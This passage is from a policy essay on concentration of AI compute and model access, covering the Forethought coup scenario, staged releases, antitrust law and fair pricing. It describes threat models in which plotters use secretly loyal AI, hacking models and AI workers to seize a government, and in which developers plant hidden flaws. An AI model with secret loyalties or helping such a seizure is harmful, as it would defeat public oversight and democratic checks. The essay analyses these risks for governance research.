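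So far, however, demand has grown even faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing by a factor of three to four each year, while the number people want is growing by a factor of about ten. The price of renting compute can therefore keep rising even as chip production reaches record levels.

Open-weight models limit the advantage of having more compute. Since January 2026, the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that both OpenAI and Anthropic refused to serve could therefore use a model nearly as good. It would still have to rent chips to run the model, and those chips became so expensive partly because open-weight models are popular.

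## Scenario studies: from exclusive access to political power

Some researchers fear that a few people with sole use of the best AI could take over a government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account. Forethought is a research group that studies how societies could cope with very rapid AI progress.

Scenario studies describe three dangers: leaders could staff armies and ministries with AI that obeys only them, developers could make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI abilities that nobody else can match. Rules on who gets compute and models most directly affect exclusive access.

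### From a technical lead to control of a government

The argument starts with one developer getting far ahead of the others. Training a frontier model costs more every year, so fewer companies can afford it, and a government might merge the leading projects to keep their work secret. The gap could widen suddenly once AI can do AI research without human help. Davidson thinks there is a 40% chance that better software alone would then bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in four months. About three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, so a rival four months behind would have a model about as outdated as GPT-2 was when ChatGPT came out. The leader could prolong its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their work.

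Access could also become unequal inside the leading company. In 2025, employees had access to new models months before the public, sometimes with few safety restrictions. Forethought expects companies to withhold the most dangerous abilities even from their own staff. A chief executive or senior official could still demand access, citing security or productivity, and might end up with a far better model than almost anyone else.

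Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run ministries, and any of them can refuse or warn the public. AI could do much of this work instead. Seizing power may also require little force. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, because the rest of the army did not stop them.

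Plotters with a superhuman hacking model could take over some of an army's robots and disable others, but only if the army already relied on autonomous weapons. Whether or not it did, they could have AI design weapons and build them secretly in automated factories. They could also use more familiar methods, with AI finding loopholes in the constitution and planning the propaganda.

Anyone trying to stop such a plot would be at a disadvantage. AI workers loyal to the plotters would not leak documents to journalists, and outside auditors can't easily inspect a system far more advanced than any they have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on models that companies use internally, adds that governments know little about what such models can do, which would help plotters act quickly and in secret.

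### The assumptions behind the conclusion

Nobody is known to have carried out a coup of this kind. The study bases its conclusion on past coups and on assumptions about what AI may become able to do, and it acknowledges that AI would have to be far more capable than it was in April 2025.

| Assumption | Reason to expect it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design | Rapid progress so far | Political success turns out to depend more on trust and personal ties than on clever plans |
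| One group gets far ahead and stays there | Rising costs and automated research | Rivals catch up within months |
| AI can replace the people a coup needs | Competition pushes armies to automate | Humans keep control of weapons, or robots take many years to build |
| Nobody stops the plot in time | Outsiders lack access and expertise | Independent auditors read the logs, and several AI systems check one another |

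The evidence on whether followers can catch up is mixed. Forethought notes that four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The best closed models have a four-month lead over open-weight ones. At the current rate of progress, that lead would hardly let anyone overthrow a government. If Davidson's 40% scenario came true, however, four months could be a huge lead, unless the followers' research also sped up soon afterwards.

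The historical examples are also a weak guide to the countries where most AI companies work. Ghana and Dahomey had fragile governments, and coups in established democracies are very rare. The study argues that democracies are safe largely because their soldiers would refuse to take part, and that machines might not refuse. This argument is plausible for an automated army, but much less so for one in which people still control most of the weapons. Secret factories would also need materials and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide.

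*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. Davidson and his colleagues offer an explanation, but it is convincing only if the capability gap is very large.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson has discussed a 10% likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, or about 0.35% a year if the risk is constant. A cap on large buyers that removed a tenth of this risk and cost $4 billion a year would be worth having if a coup did more than about $11 trillion of harm, which a coup in the United States easily could. As before, the benefit disappears if the authority adds as much risk as the cap removes. The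 10% is a rough judgement that covers all three dangers, and nobody has measured how much a cap would reduce it.

### Sharing access

Forethought mainly recommends giving more people access, with different rules for different abilities. Developers should usually share strategic planning and similar skills with the public, since these are useful to many people and one person's monopoly on them would be dangerous. They should share hacking skills first with people who protect critical systems. Employees and auditors should have the best AI research tools, so that nobody can build an AI with a secret loyalty that others can't detect. Military abilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them. If an ability is too dangerous to share, trusted outsiders should at least be able to monitor how others use it.

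Governments should also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Two arms companies aren't independent if both use the same developer's AI to design their weapons, because that developer could put the same hidden flaw in both companies' weapons.

Another proposal is for developers to disclose how they use their compute, which sales records can't show. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. If a company with a similar split moved a tenth of its research machines to a secret project, its customers wouldn't notice and its leases wouldn't change.

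### A limit on one buyer or a duty to supply several

Forethought most fears a developer keeping every copy of a powerful new model for itself, which a limit on sales doesn't prevent. For example, if a developer can run 100 copies, a rule that no customer may buy more than 40 prevents one customer from getting most of them, but the developer can still keep all 100.

A duty to supply at least three independent customers would end the developer's exclusive access. But the developer could comply by selling 98 copies to a political ally and one each to two universities. To prevent both exclusive access and such lopsided sales, the law would need a duty to supply and a cap that also counts the developer's own use.

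Under a cap, the seller can still turn away any customer it distrusts, but a duty to supply may force it to serve customers it would rather refuse, so somebody has to decide who qualifies. If that person is the head of state, the duty may only move exclusive access from the company to the government. Forethought therefore wants access to extend to the executive and the legislature, and to members of several parties.

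Countries could also create a duty to supply by contract. *Cut Off*, Leicht's 2026 essay on access to frontier AI, proposes that American allies offer cheap electricity to data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. A company that broke its promise would lose the power for an expensive data centre. This would not require a new regulator, but it would do little for countries without spare electricity.

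### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and OpenAI later limited the release of a similar model. A year earlier, Forethought had predicted that developers would probably keep advanced hacking abilities from the public, and had recommended sharing them with defenders first. The releases fit that prediction and at least partly follow that advice.

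They are weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario. Two competing companies had such models at about the same time, and outside organisations were using them, so nobody had exclusive access in Forethought's sense. There is also no sign that anyone turned the head start into political power. However, Anthropic chose who would get Mythos, and those it left out, including governments, had to rely on a private company's judgement about whose computers most needed protection.

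Leicht expects restricted access to become normal, for reasons that would apply even if every developer meant well. Companies want to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and stop competitors from training cheaper models on their models' answers. They also lack the compute to serve everyone, since each additional user takes up expensive machines. The price of a given ability falls over time, but the newest model usually costs more to run than the one before. Leicht also thinks that once the American government has a formal say in who gets a model, it will eventually use that power as leverage in trade disputes and other negotiations.

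He imagines a future model going first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies, then to customers who pass strict checks, and only months later to everyone else. This is closer to the coup scenario than the Mythos release was, because a few officials would have the model before anyone outside the government and the model's developer could test it. But a delay of a few months would be much less dangerous than permanent exclusive access, unless AI was improving very fast.

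Leicht does not want this future, and he mainly proposes reducing the need for restrictions. He would protect computer systems and screen the making of dangerous biological materials, so that wide release does less harm, and he would build many more data centres. A cap could therefore narrow access to models if it discouraged large buyers from paying for new data centres.

### When sharing access increases danger

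Giving more people a dangerous ability makes it harder for one group to overpower the rest, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse it. A simple calculation with invented figures suggests when preventing a takeover and preventing misuse conflict. In this example, if one holder of a powerful model tries to seize power, each of the others has an independent 50% chance of stopping it. Each holder also has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model in some other way or letting a criminal steal it.

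| Independent holders | Chance that nobody stops an attempted seizure | Yearly chance of other misuse or theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | 63% |

For an AI ability that could help someone dominate others, the best number of holders is often more than one but still small. Going from one holder to five makes a seizure of power far less likely to succeed and adds little other risk, while going from ten to a thousand hardly improves protection and makes misuse or theft likely. Forethought takes a similar view, and warns that an ability officially available to nobody may in practice be available to one insider who can switch off the safeguards.

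However, the holders have to be independent of each other. Five agencies that report to the same president may count as one holder, and five companies may too if they run the model on the same cloud provider's machines.

The conflict disappears if an ability does little damage in the wrong hands. Letting everyone use a model that drafts laws or plans election campaigns reduces one party's advantage and gives terrorists little help. The conflict is most severe where a single misuse could kill a great many people, as with designing a biological weapon. Even the small increase in risk from having five holders instead of one might then be too much, and it would be better to let several bodies supervise the work without giving each of them the model.

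Hacking falls between these cases. Wide access is risky until defenders have repaired the flaws a model can find, because anyone with the model can exploit them. It is much safer after the repairs, at least until the next model finds new flaws. Staged release can therefore limit both dangers if each stage has an end date and more than one body chooses the early users.

For compute, the two aims conflict less often. A seller that splits a very large order among five developers it already knows reduces concentration without supplying unknown buyers. The risk of misuse grows when a cap pushes chips towards resellers that don't check who their customers are.

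### Gradual concentration without a coup

Other researchers think power could become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. Qureshi reports that Hadshar thinks elections could continue but lose much of their effect, because courts, parliaments and other checks developed to work at human speed. Hadshar explains how this might happen in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy, educated workers pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken, and governments might give more weight to those companies' wishes.

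*AI Behind Closed Doors* also describes an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government relies on a company's AI for critical work until it can no longer manage without it. Buying from several suppliers would help prevent this too.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that companies with better AI could see earlier than others which resources will matter, and buy up semiconductor materials or sign exclusive deals for the best power station sites. The sellers would agree willingly because they would not yet know what those resources were worth. A cap would be more useful against this slow accumulation than against a sudden coup, since it could apply years before anyone became too powerful to regulate.

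*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a much faster route, warning of "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligent system. Hadshar's profile is less certain. It lists trends that might keep power dispersed, such as strong competition, consumers' access to ever better models, and AI that makes governments more transparent. It also discusses the objections that efforts to prevent concentration might backfire and that some concentration could reduce other risks. Forethought accepts part of the second objection, since a single national project could avoid a dangerous race between developers and better protect its models from theft, but still advises against such a project unless other risks make it necessary.

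### Is there a decisive share of compute?

Setting a cap requires a number, but none of these studies estimates what share of the world's compute would let its holder take political control. The 60% figure in 80,000 Hours' profile describes a merged company in a fictional story and is not a threshold estimate. Epoch AI projects that two developers could be using four fifths of the world's compute within five years, but the projection does not cover when they would become a political danger.

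One reason there is no estimate is that nobody knows how much work a given amount of compute will do. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a single AI project might control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The low figure is a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work full-time in research and development worldwide, while at the high figure a thousandth of the project's compute would provide the equivalent of more than twice that many people.

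Software matters as much as chips. Forethought cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls threefold each year. If this also held for running models, a developer with 10% of the world's compute and software three years ahead of everyone else's could do three times as much work as all its rivals combined. A developer with 60% of the compute but software two years behind could do less than a fifth as much work as its rivals combined. A 40% cap on each developer's share of compute would restrict only the second developer, even though the first would be dominant.

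The amount of compute a developer can devote to one task may also matter more than its share of total compute. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, Forethought, 2026) describes recent models that keep improving when they spend far more compute on a problem than they normally did in training. It mentions a budget of 10^24 operations for a very important task, such as finding a more efficient way to train AI. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. At a third of that speed, OpenAI could finish the task in about 15 minutes with all the compute it had at the end of 2025, while a university with 200 H100s would need almost three months.

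The university and OpenAI could have the same model and get very different results. A duty to share a model would therefore achieve little unless recipients also got enough compute to run it well. Tillman thinks developers have begun to master this kind of scaling only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. The advantage may therefore be smaller in politics than in mathematics or hacking, where progress is easy to check.

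Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a "meaningful share" of the world's AI compute. The share needed for this protection may be much smaller than the share needed to control others, but the forecast gives no figure.

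## Competition law and duties to sell on fair terms

The competition laws of the United States and the European Union already apply to AI companies, so an authority could challenge some large sales without a new statute. Courts have also spent more than a century deciding what share of a market is too large for competition, although nobody knows what share of the world's compute would be politically dangerous. However, legislators wrote these laws mainly to deal with cartels, monopolies and mergers, and not with transactions such as a five-year lease of a data centre.

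### Exclusive contracts

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 3 of the Clayton Act (1914) adds a rule on exclusive contracts for goods, which covers chips but not rented compute. Under either law, someone challenging an exclusive contract has to define the market and show that the contract closes off so much of it, for so long, that rivals can't compete effectively. Judges rarely object if the contract closes off less than 30% or 40% of the market, and they also consider the reasons for the contract and how easily either side can end it.

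The leading case resembles a large compute reservation. Tampa Electric, a Florida power company, agreed to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. The supplier backed out, arguing that the contract was illegal. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the contract because Tampa Electric needed less than 1% of the coal that producers in the region could sell. Colossus 1 had less than 2% of the world's running compute, so Anthropic's lease would easily pass the same test. A challenger would have to define the market much more narrowly, for example as very large clusters available in the United States in one year.

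Promises not to supply rivals are easier to challenge when the buyer's only benefit from them is keeping supplies from those rivals. Making aluminium takes a great deal of electricity, and in the early twentieth century the aluminium producer Alcoa had contracts in which power companies promised not to supply its competitors. A court order ended several of these promises in 1912. Alcoa had been paying to keep electricity from its competitors, and an AI developer that paid cloud companies to turn its rivals away would be doing the same with compute.

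### Dominant buyers and sellers

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers companies acting alone. A challenger has to prove that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals, since growing large by making a better product is legal. In a 1945 judgment against Alcoa, the court held that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI used between 11% and 15% of what was running at the end of 2025, both below 33%. Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI GPUs, so it could be found to have monopoly power as a seller.

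Under American antitrust law, it is hard to win a case against even a dominant buyer for buying too much. Weyerhaeuser, an American timber company, bought about 65% of the alder logs in its region, and a smaller sawmill that had to close accused it of deliberately overpaying to keep logs from its rivals. The sawmill won a jury verdict, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 2007. The Court said the sawmill had to prove that the high bids had made Weyerhaeuser sell its own lumber at a loss, and that Weyerhaeuser would probably earn the loss back later by paying less for logs.

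This test works poorly for compute. A developer that leases chips and leaves them idle sells nothing made with them, so there is no price to compare with its costs. Many AI companies also sell at a loss while they grow, which could make honest expansion look like an attack on rivals.

A supplier that simply refuses to sell to a customer faces little antitrust risk in the United States. The legal scholar Erik Hovenkamp writes in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) that the standard for such cases is virtually impossible to meet. Courts worry that forced sharing would discourage companies from building valuable assets and would require judges to set prices.

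Recent cases have depended on whether the refusal-to-deal standard applies. *Antitrust Antidote*, by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and Wilson, reports that two district courts declined to apply it in 2025, in cases against Google's advertising business and the concert company Live Nation. But a 2026 instalment by Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues reports that a federal appeals court treated Apple's alleged refusal to keep sharing certain data with app developers as an ordinary refusal to deal.

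Refusing to sell can differ from selling with a condition attached. A cloud company might refuse to rent chips to a start-up, or rent them only if the start-up does not use a competing cloud. In a case against Facebook, a court treated the two as equivalent, which a Justice Department official criticised in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades, Antitrust Division, Delivers Remarks*. The criticism seems right for compute, because the condition also takes a customer away from the competing cloud.

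EU law is somewhat stricter. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, and courts presume dominance above a 50% market share. A dominant company must supply a rival if the rival can't do without the input, refusal would probably eliminate competition, and there is no good reason to refuse. In a 2025 case about Google's software for cars, the EU's highest court relaxed the first condition for platforms built for others to use. A dominant cloud company that rents to the public might therefore find it harder to exclude one competitor, although no cloud company has half of the world's AI compute.

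Such cases are also slow. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC lost five years later, after the judge found that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube (Batt and Dinçer, 2025, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). Most of the chips in a dispute about compute would be obsolete after five years.

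### Political power alone is no offence

When Senator John Sherman defended his antitrust bill in 1890, he compared monopolists to kings. Modern courts ask whether conduct has harmed competition, usually through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less innovation, though some scholars still want judges to consider the political effects of concentration. Courts also protect lobbying, and in 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways did not break the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt the trucking industry.

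Competition law is poorly suited to limiting political power, so such a limit needs its own statute. Judges have no accepted way to measure a company's political influence, and an official who could break up companies for having too much of it could use that power against the government's critics. For example, if a developer gave one political party sole use of a model that was extraordinarily good at persuading voters, competition law probably couldn't stop the deal unless it also shut rivals out of some market.

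### When a contract counts as a merger

Merger law is easier to use, because an authority can act on probable harm before it happens. Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers purchases of shares or assets, including small stakes, that may substantially lessen competition. The chemical company du Pont owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabric. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled the holding illegal because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic raise a similar concern, as do Nvidia's investments in its customers. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds during the year, some of it in AI developers that use its chips.

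Merger law applies less clearly to leases. American courts have sometimes treated a long exclusive licence as an acquisition of assets, and the same reasoning could apply to a five-year lease of a whole data centre. EU merger rules apply only if the buyer gains lasting control of something that earns its own revenue on a market. Colossus 1 would have been a doubtful case, since xAI had built it to run its own models and had no revenue from outside tenants.

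Partnerships have often not been subject to merger review. In 2024 and 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, or Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, as mergers. The OECD warns that companies can also extend their market power by hiring a start-up's key staff instead of buying the start-up, and recommends more flexible merger rules.

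Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a chip start-up, will test American antitrust law. Nvidia got access to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive, while Groq remained a separate company. The Justice Department is examining whether the companies structured the deal to limit antitrust scrutiny, according to a Bloomberg report described in IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%*.

### What the authorities have found

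The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. FTC staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received from their cloud partners on those partners' cloud services. At least one developer could not release a new model itself until it was available on its partner's cloud.

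One cloud company complained internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers", and linked steep discounts to hoarding. Another document from 2023 described a growing number of start-ups that the company couldn't serve because they needed bursts of capacity and couldn't commit to long contracts. Some partners got much larger discounts than certain advertised ones, although Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU machines for three-year commitments.

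The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They listed possible effects to watch, such as a cloud company favouring its partner when other developers want compute. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts but advised readers to skip that list or read it very sceptically, because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. He became the FTC's chairman a few days later. His criticism does not apply to the internal documents, which are good evidence that large customers crowded out small ones in 2023, though they are not evidence that anyone did so deliberately.

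Competition authorities in OECD countries had taken little enforcement action on AI compute by 2025. In November 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the Justice Department had opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, but did not say what the investigation covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. On 6 December Todd Blanche of the Justice Department confirmed that it was investigating Nvidia. UNN's *The United States is investigating Nvidia* reports that he said the reason was Nvidia's position and the companies it works with, not any probable crime. He didn't say whether this was the antitrust investigation Semafor had reported.

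### Restricted access as a group boycott

The legal scholar Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, may break section 1 of the Sherman Act. More than 40 companies had access to a model that outsiders couldn't get, and they shared what they learned from it. Singh calls this a possible concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott. Some group boycotts are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without asking how much harm they did.

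Singh's two examples of the possible harm are that Google can repair its browser before smaller competitors repair theirs, and that CrowdStrike gets a head start on smaller security companies. Rivals that regularly exchange technical information might also compete less in other ways. Singh suspects that safety could be a pretext and recalls that OpenAI once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

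Anthropic's best reply is that it chose the members itself. In 1998 the Supreme Court limited the *per se* rule on boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. If each member only signed a contract with Anthropic, Singh would need further evidence, such as CrowdStrike asking Anthropic to keep smaller security companies out. Anthropic could also, almost certainly legally, have released Mythos to nobody, and a rule that punished partial release would encourage developers to keep such models to themselves.

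A court would then probably weigh the project's harms against its benefits under the "rule of reason". Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* describes how an appeals court did this with an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue. Despite the "joint venture" label, the court ruled against the alliance, which had reduced output without any benefit the airlines couldn't have achieved otherwise. Glasswing compares well with that alliance because repairs to widely used software also protect people outside the group. But members can make those repairs without using Mythos to improve their own products or discussing their commercial plans, and Singh's argument is strongest against such side benefits.

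Singh proposes that a company ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. The review could examine how long the exclusivity lasts, what members may share and what they may use the model for. It can be quick, as it was for suppliers of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The letter doesn't rule out a later case, but it makes one much less likely.

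### Why sellers can't agree on a limit themselves

If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all feared that one developer was becoming too powerful and agreed never to rent it more than a tenth of their capacity, they would be taking a serious legal risk, however good their motives. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that the ban helped prevent unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

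A lawsuit from September 2026 relies on the same principle. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an agreement to develop AI more slowly, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as saying that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

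The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement, and several executives can hold the same opinion without having made one. According to the Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, they allege that the coordination began months earlier and cite a July statement by senior employees of several laboratories. They don't object to any company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

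Under those two exceptions, sellers of compute could also legally limit sales to a large buyer. Each could adopt its own cap, but the first to do so would lose business to the others. Or they could ask for a law that binds them all. Amodei proposed something in between, a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. A waiver for talks about which customers to limit would be harder to keep narrow, because companies allowed to discuss how much to sell to a customer could easily move on to discussing what to charge it.

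### Equal prices and quantity discounts

If an authority can't stop a large sale, it might still require the seller to treat other buyers fairly. The main American law of this kind for ordinary goods is the Robinson-Patman Act, which Congress passed in 1936 to strengthen the Clayton Act's ban on price discrimination and protect small shops from chain stores. Under the act, a seller may not charge competing buyers different prices for the same goods if this may harm competition, unless it is matching a rival seller's offer or the difference reflects real cost savings.

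The act covers chips that Nvidia sells to two competing American cloud companies. It does not cover rented compute or API access, because these are services. It also does not cover exports. The price clause in the GAIN AI Act would address those, but only to protect American buyers.

Nvidia's largest customers pay 5% to 10% less per server than smaller clouds, according to SemiAnalysis. Suppose a server sells for $400,000, and each order, whatever its size, costs the seller $50,000 in engineering help and paperwork. That comes to $5,000 per server on an order of ten and $50 on an order of a thousand. The large order saves the seller $4,950 per server, which justifies a discount of about 1.2%. A 7% discount would be $28,000, so most of it would need another explanation.

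The seller may well have a legitimate reason to offer a large buyer better terms. A large early order can help it reserve factory capacity or borrow more cheaply. These savings are real but hard to assign to one customer. If officials rejected all such explanations, everyone would pay for costs that a large order avoids, but a duty to sell on fair terms would achieve nothing if they accepted every one.

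A seller can also offer a volume discount to every buyer when few can buy enough to qualify. Morton Salt, an American salt producer, charged $1.60 a case for small orders and $1.35 to customers that bought 50,000 cases in a year. Only five companies, all large chains, ever bought enough to get the lowest price. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against Morton because small shops could not obtain the discount. Cloud discounts for customers that commit to spending billions raise the same problem.

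The Robinson-Patman Act allows the FTC to limit quantity discounts, even those justified by lower costs, if so few buyers can use them that they promote monopoly. The FTC tried this once, with tyres in the early 1950s, and lost in court. It later neglected the act for more than two decades, until it sued Southern Glazer's, a large alcohol distributor, in December 2024. EU law also bars dominant companies from putting some customers at a competitive disadvantage through unequal terms, and unlike the US act, that rule covers services.

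### A duty to serve everyone

Common carriers, such as railways, have a broader duty to serve anyone who will pay a reasonable price, without undue preference. When American railways had too few coal wagons, federal regulators applied this duty by making them share the wagons among mines according to how much coal each mine could produce. In 1910 the Supreme Court upheld an order that counted wagons carrying coal for the railway's own engines toward each mine's share, so that a mine couldn't get extra wagons by supplying the railway.

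A similar rule for compute would have to count the capacity that Amazon and Google use themselves. It would also give developers a reason to exaggerate their needs if it allocated compute in proportion to the needs they stated. Mine owners had a similar reason to build more capacity than they needed, because mines with higher ratings got more wagons.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, American legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose applying public-utility law to AI. They argue that antitrust cases come too late and fix one problem at a time, while rules set in advance can prevent harm. Their options include requiring equal access, regulating prices, banning companies from owning businesses at several levels of the supply chain, and creating publicly run computing services. They think such rules would help innovation by better protecting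 start-ups from unfair treatment by the cloud companies they depend on.

Narechania and Sitaraman reject the usual objection that AI changes too fast for regulation, arguing that the models change quickly but the structure of the industry does not. This is convincing for chip manufacturing, where TSMC and ASML still dominate, but less so for cloud computing, where CoreWeave grew about tenfold in two years and SpaceX became a major supplier in 2026. A duty to serve everyone would need an exception for suspicious customers.

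### China's conditions on Nvidia

An authority can also impose a duty to supply as a condition of approving a merger, as China did in 2020 when Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of equipment that connects chips in a data centre, for $6.9 billion. Nvidia had more than 95% of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators, and Mellanox had more than 80% of the market for one kind of networking equipment. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) explains that China's regulator feared the merged company would force customers to buy both products together.

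Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. It could not force them to buy its products as a bundle, and its equipment had to keep working with competitors' products. It also had to let customers stockpile up to a year's supply, a condition that Akin Gump links to fears of tighter American export rules. Nvidia had to wait six years before it could ask to be released from these duties. Two of the seven conditions were secret, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing puts strings on approval* (2020).

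*An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China* (Bai, Man and Yan, 2022) explains that, in practice, Chinese regulators judge FRAND terms by comparing them with what customers got before the merger and what similar customers get now. The EU often also compares them with the terms the company gives its own businesses. This last comparison matters most for a cloud company that rents chips to developers while building its own models.

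Bai and colleagues also describe how China has capped prices in other mergers. When SK Hynix bought Intel's storage business, its prices could not exceed the average of the past 24 months, apart from adjustments for inflation and input costs. That cap would hardly work for AI chips, because Nvidia introduces a new design every year and its newest chip has no 24-month price history. In another case, the regulator let the company set a "fair and reasonable" price for new products in their first year and capped later prices at that year's average. Under that rule, Nvidia could charge what it liked for a new chip in its first year, when the chip matters most.

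Enforcement is another weakness. China usually relies on law firms or accounting firms to monitor compliance, and Bai and colleagues doubt that they can judge whether two chip contracts are equivalent. The EU has sometimes given customers fast arbitration or used technical experts. A university that was denied a fair price for chips would need a decision within weeks.

Nvidia's duties soon conflicted with American policy. From 2022 the United States restricted exports of its best chips to China, so Nvidia could no longer supply them to everyone. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced in a single sentence that Nvidia had broken the conditions, according to PBS's *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*. The regulator named no penalty and said it would investigate further. Globes' *China alleges Nvidia violated antitrust laws in buying Mellanox* (2025) reports that Nvidia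 said it complied with the law "in all respects" and referred to the effect of export controls. After a trade truce that November, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies.

The regulator didn't say which condition Nvidia had broken, so outsiders cannot judge whether the finding was justified. The episode still shows how governments can use a duty to sell on fair terms to bargain with each other. This would be harder if regulators published their conditions and explained their findings.

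### What makes a price fair?

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be unfair even if both sides agree to it and gain from it. In an English case from 1903, for example, the captain of a tug offered to save a ship for "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's captain accepted. The court later cut the payment to £200. The rescue was worth far more than £1,000 to the ship's owners, but the tug's captain had taken advantage of them when nobody else was there to help.

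Wertheimer held that a fair price is roughly what the good would cost in a competitive market, where neither side can exploit the other's special weakness. Suppose a university is halfway through a project, and moving its data would take months. If its cloud company doubles the rent, the increase is unfair by this standard if rents elsewhere have stayed the same, but not if they have doubled everywhere because many people want chips. Wertheimer also thought the state shouldn't always forbid an unfair deal, since the weaker side may be worse off without it.

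In "The Ethics of Price Gouging" (2008), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that when a disaster makes something scarce, a high price leads people to buy only what they need and encourages others to bring more. He also argues that a seller who charges a lot does more for the victims than people who bring nothing, whom nobody blames. Similarly, the rise in H100 rents in 2026 gave some tenants more reason to sublet chips and investors more reason to build data centres.

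Zwolinski's argument is weaker where supply can't increase quickly or some buyers are much richer than others. The philosopher Jeremy Snyder replied in 2009 that high prices can deny poor people fair access to essential goods. His objection applies to a hospital that can't afford to defend its computers, but not to a start-up that wants to make a slightly better image generator.

Wertheimer's standard is also hard to apply to a market with one dominant seller, because nobody can observe the competitive price. American law largely avoids the problem by letting a lawful monopolist charge what it can. EU courts compare a dominant company's price with its costs, then ask whether the price is unfair in itself or in comparison with competing products. Nvidia's gross margin was 71% in its 2026 financial year, so goods it sold for $100 cost it about $29 to supply. The $29 leaves out most of the cost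 of designing the chips, so the gap between price and full cost is smaller than these figures suggest. While factories are full, a lower price would also leave Nvidia to decide who got its chips first.

### Equal prices and unequal budgets

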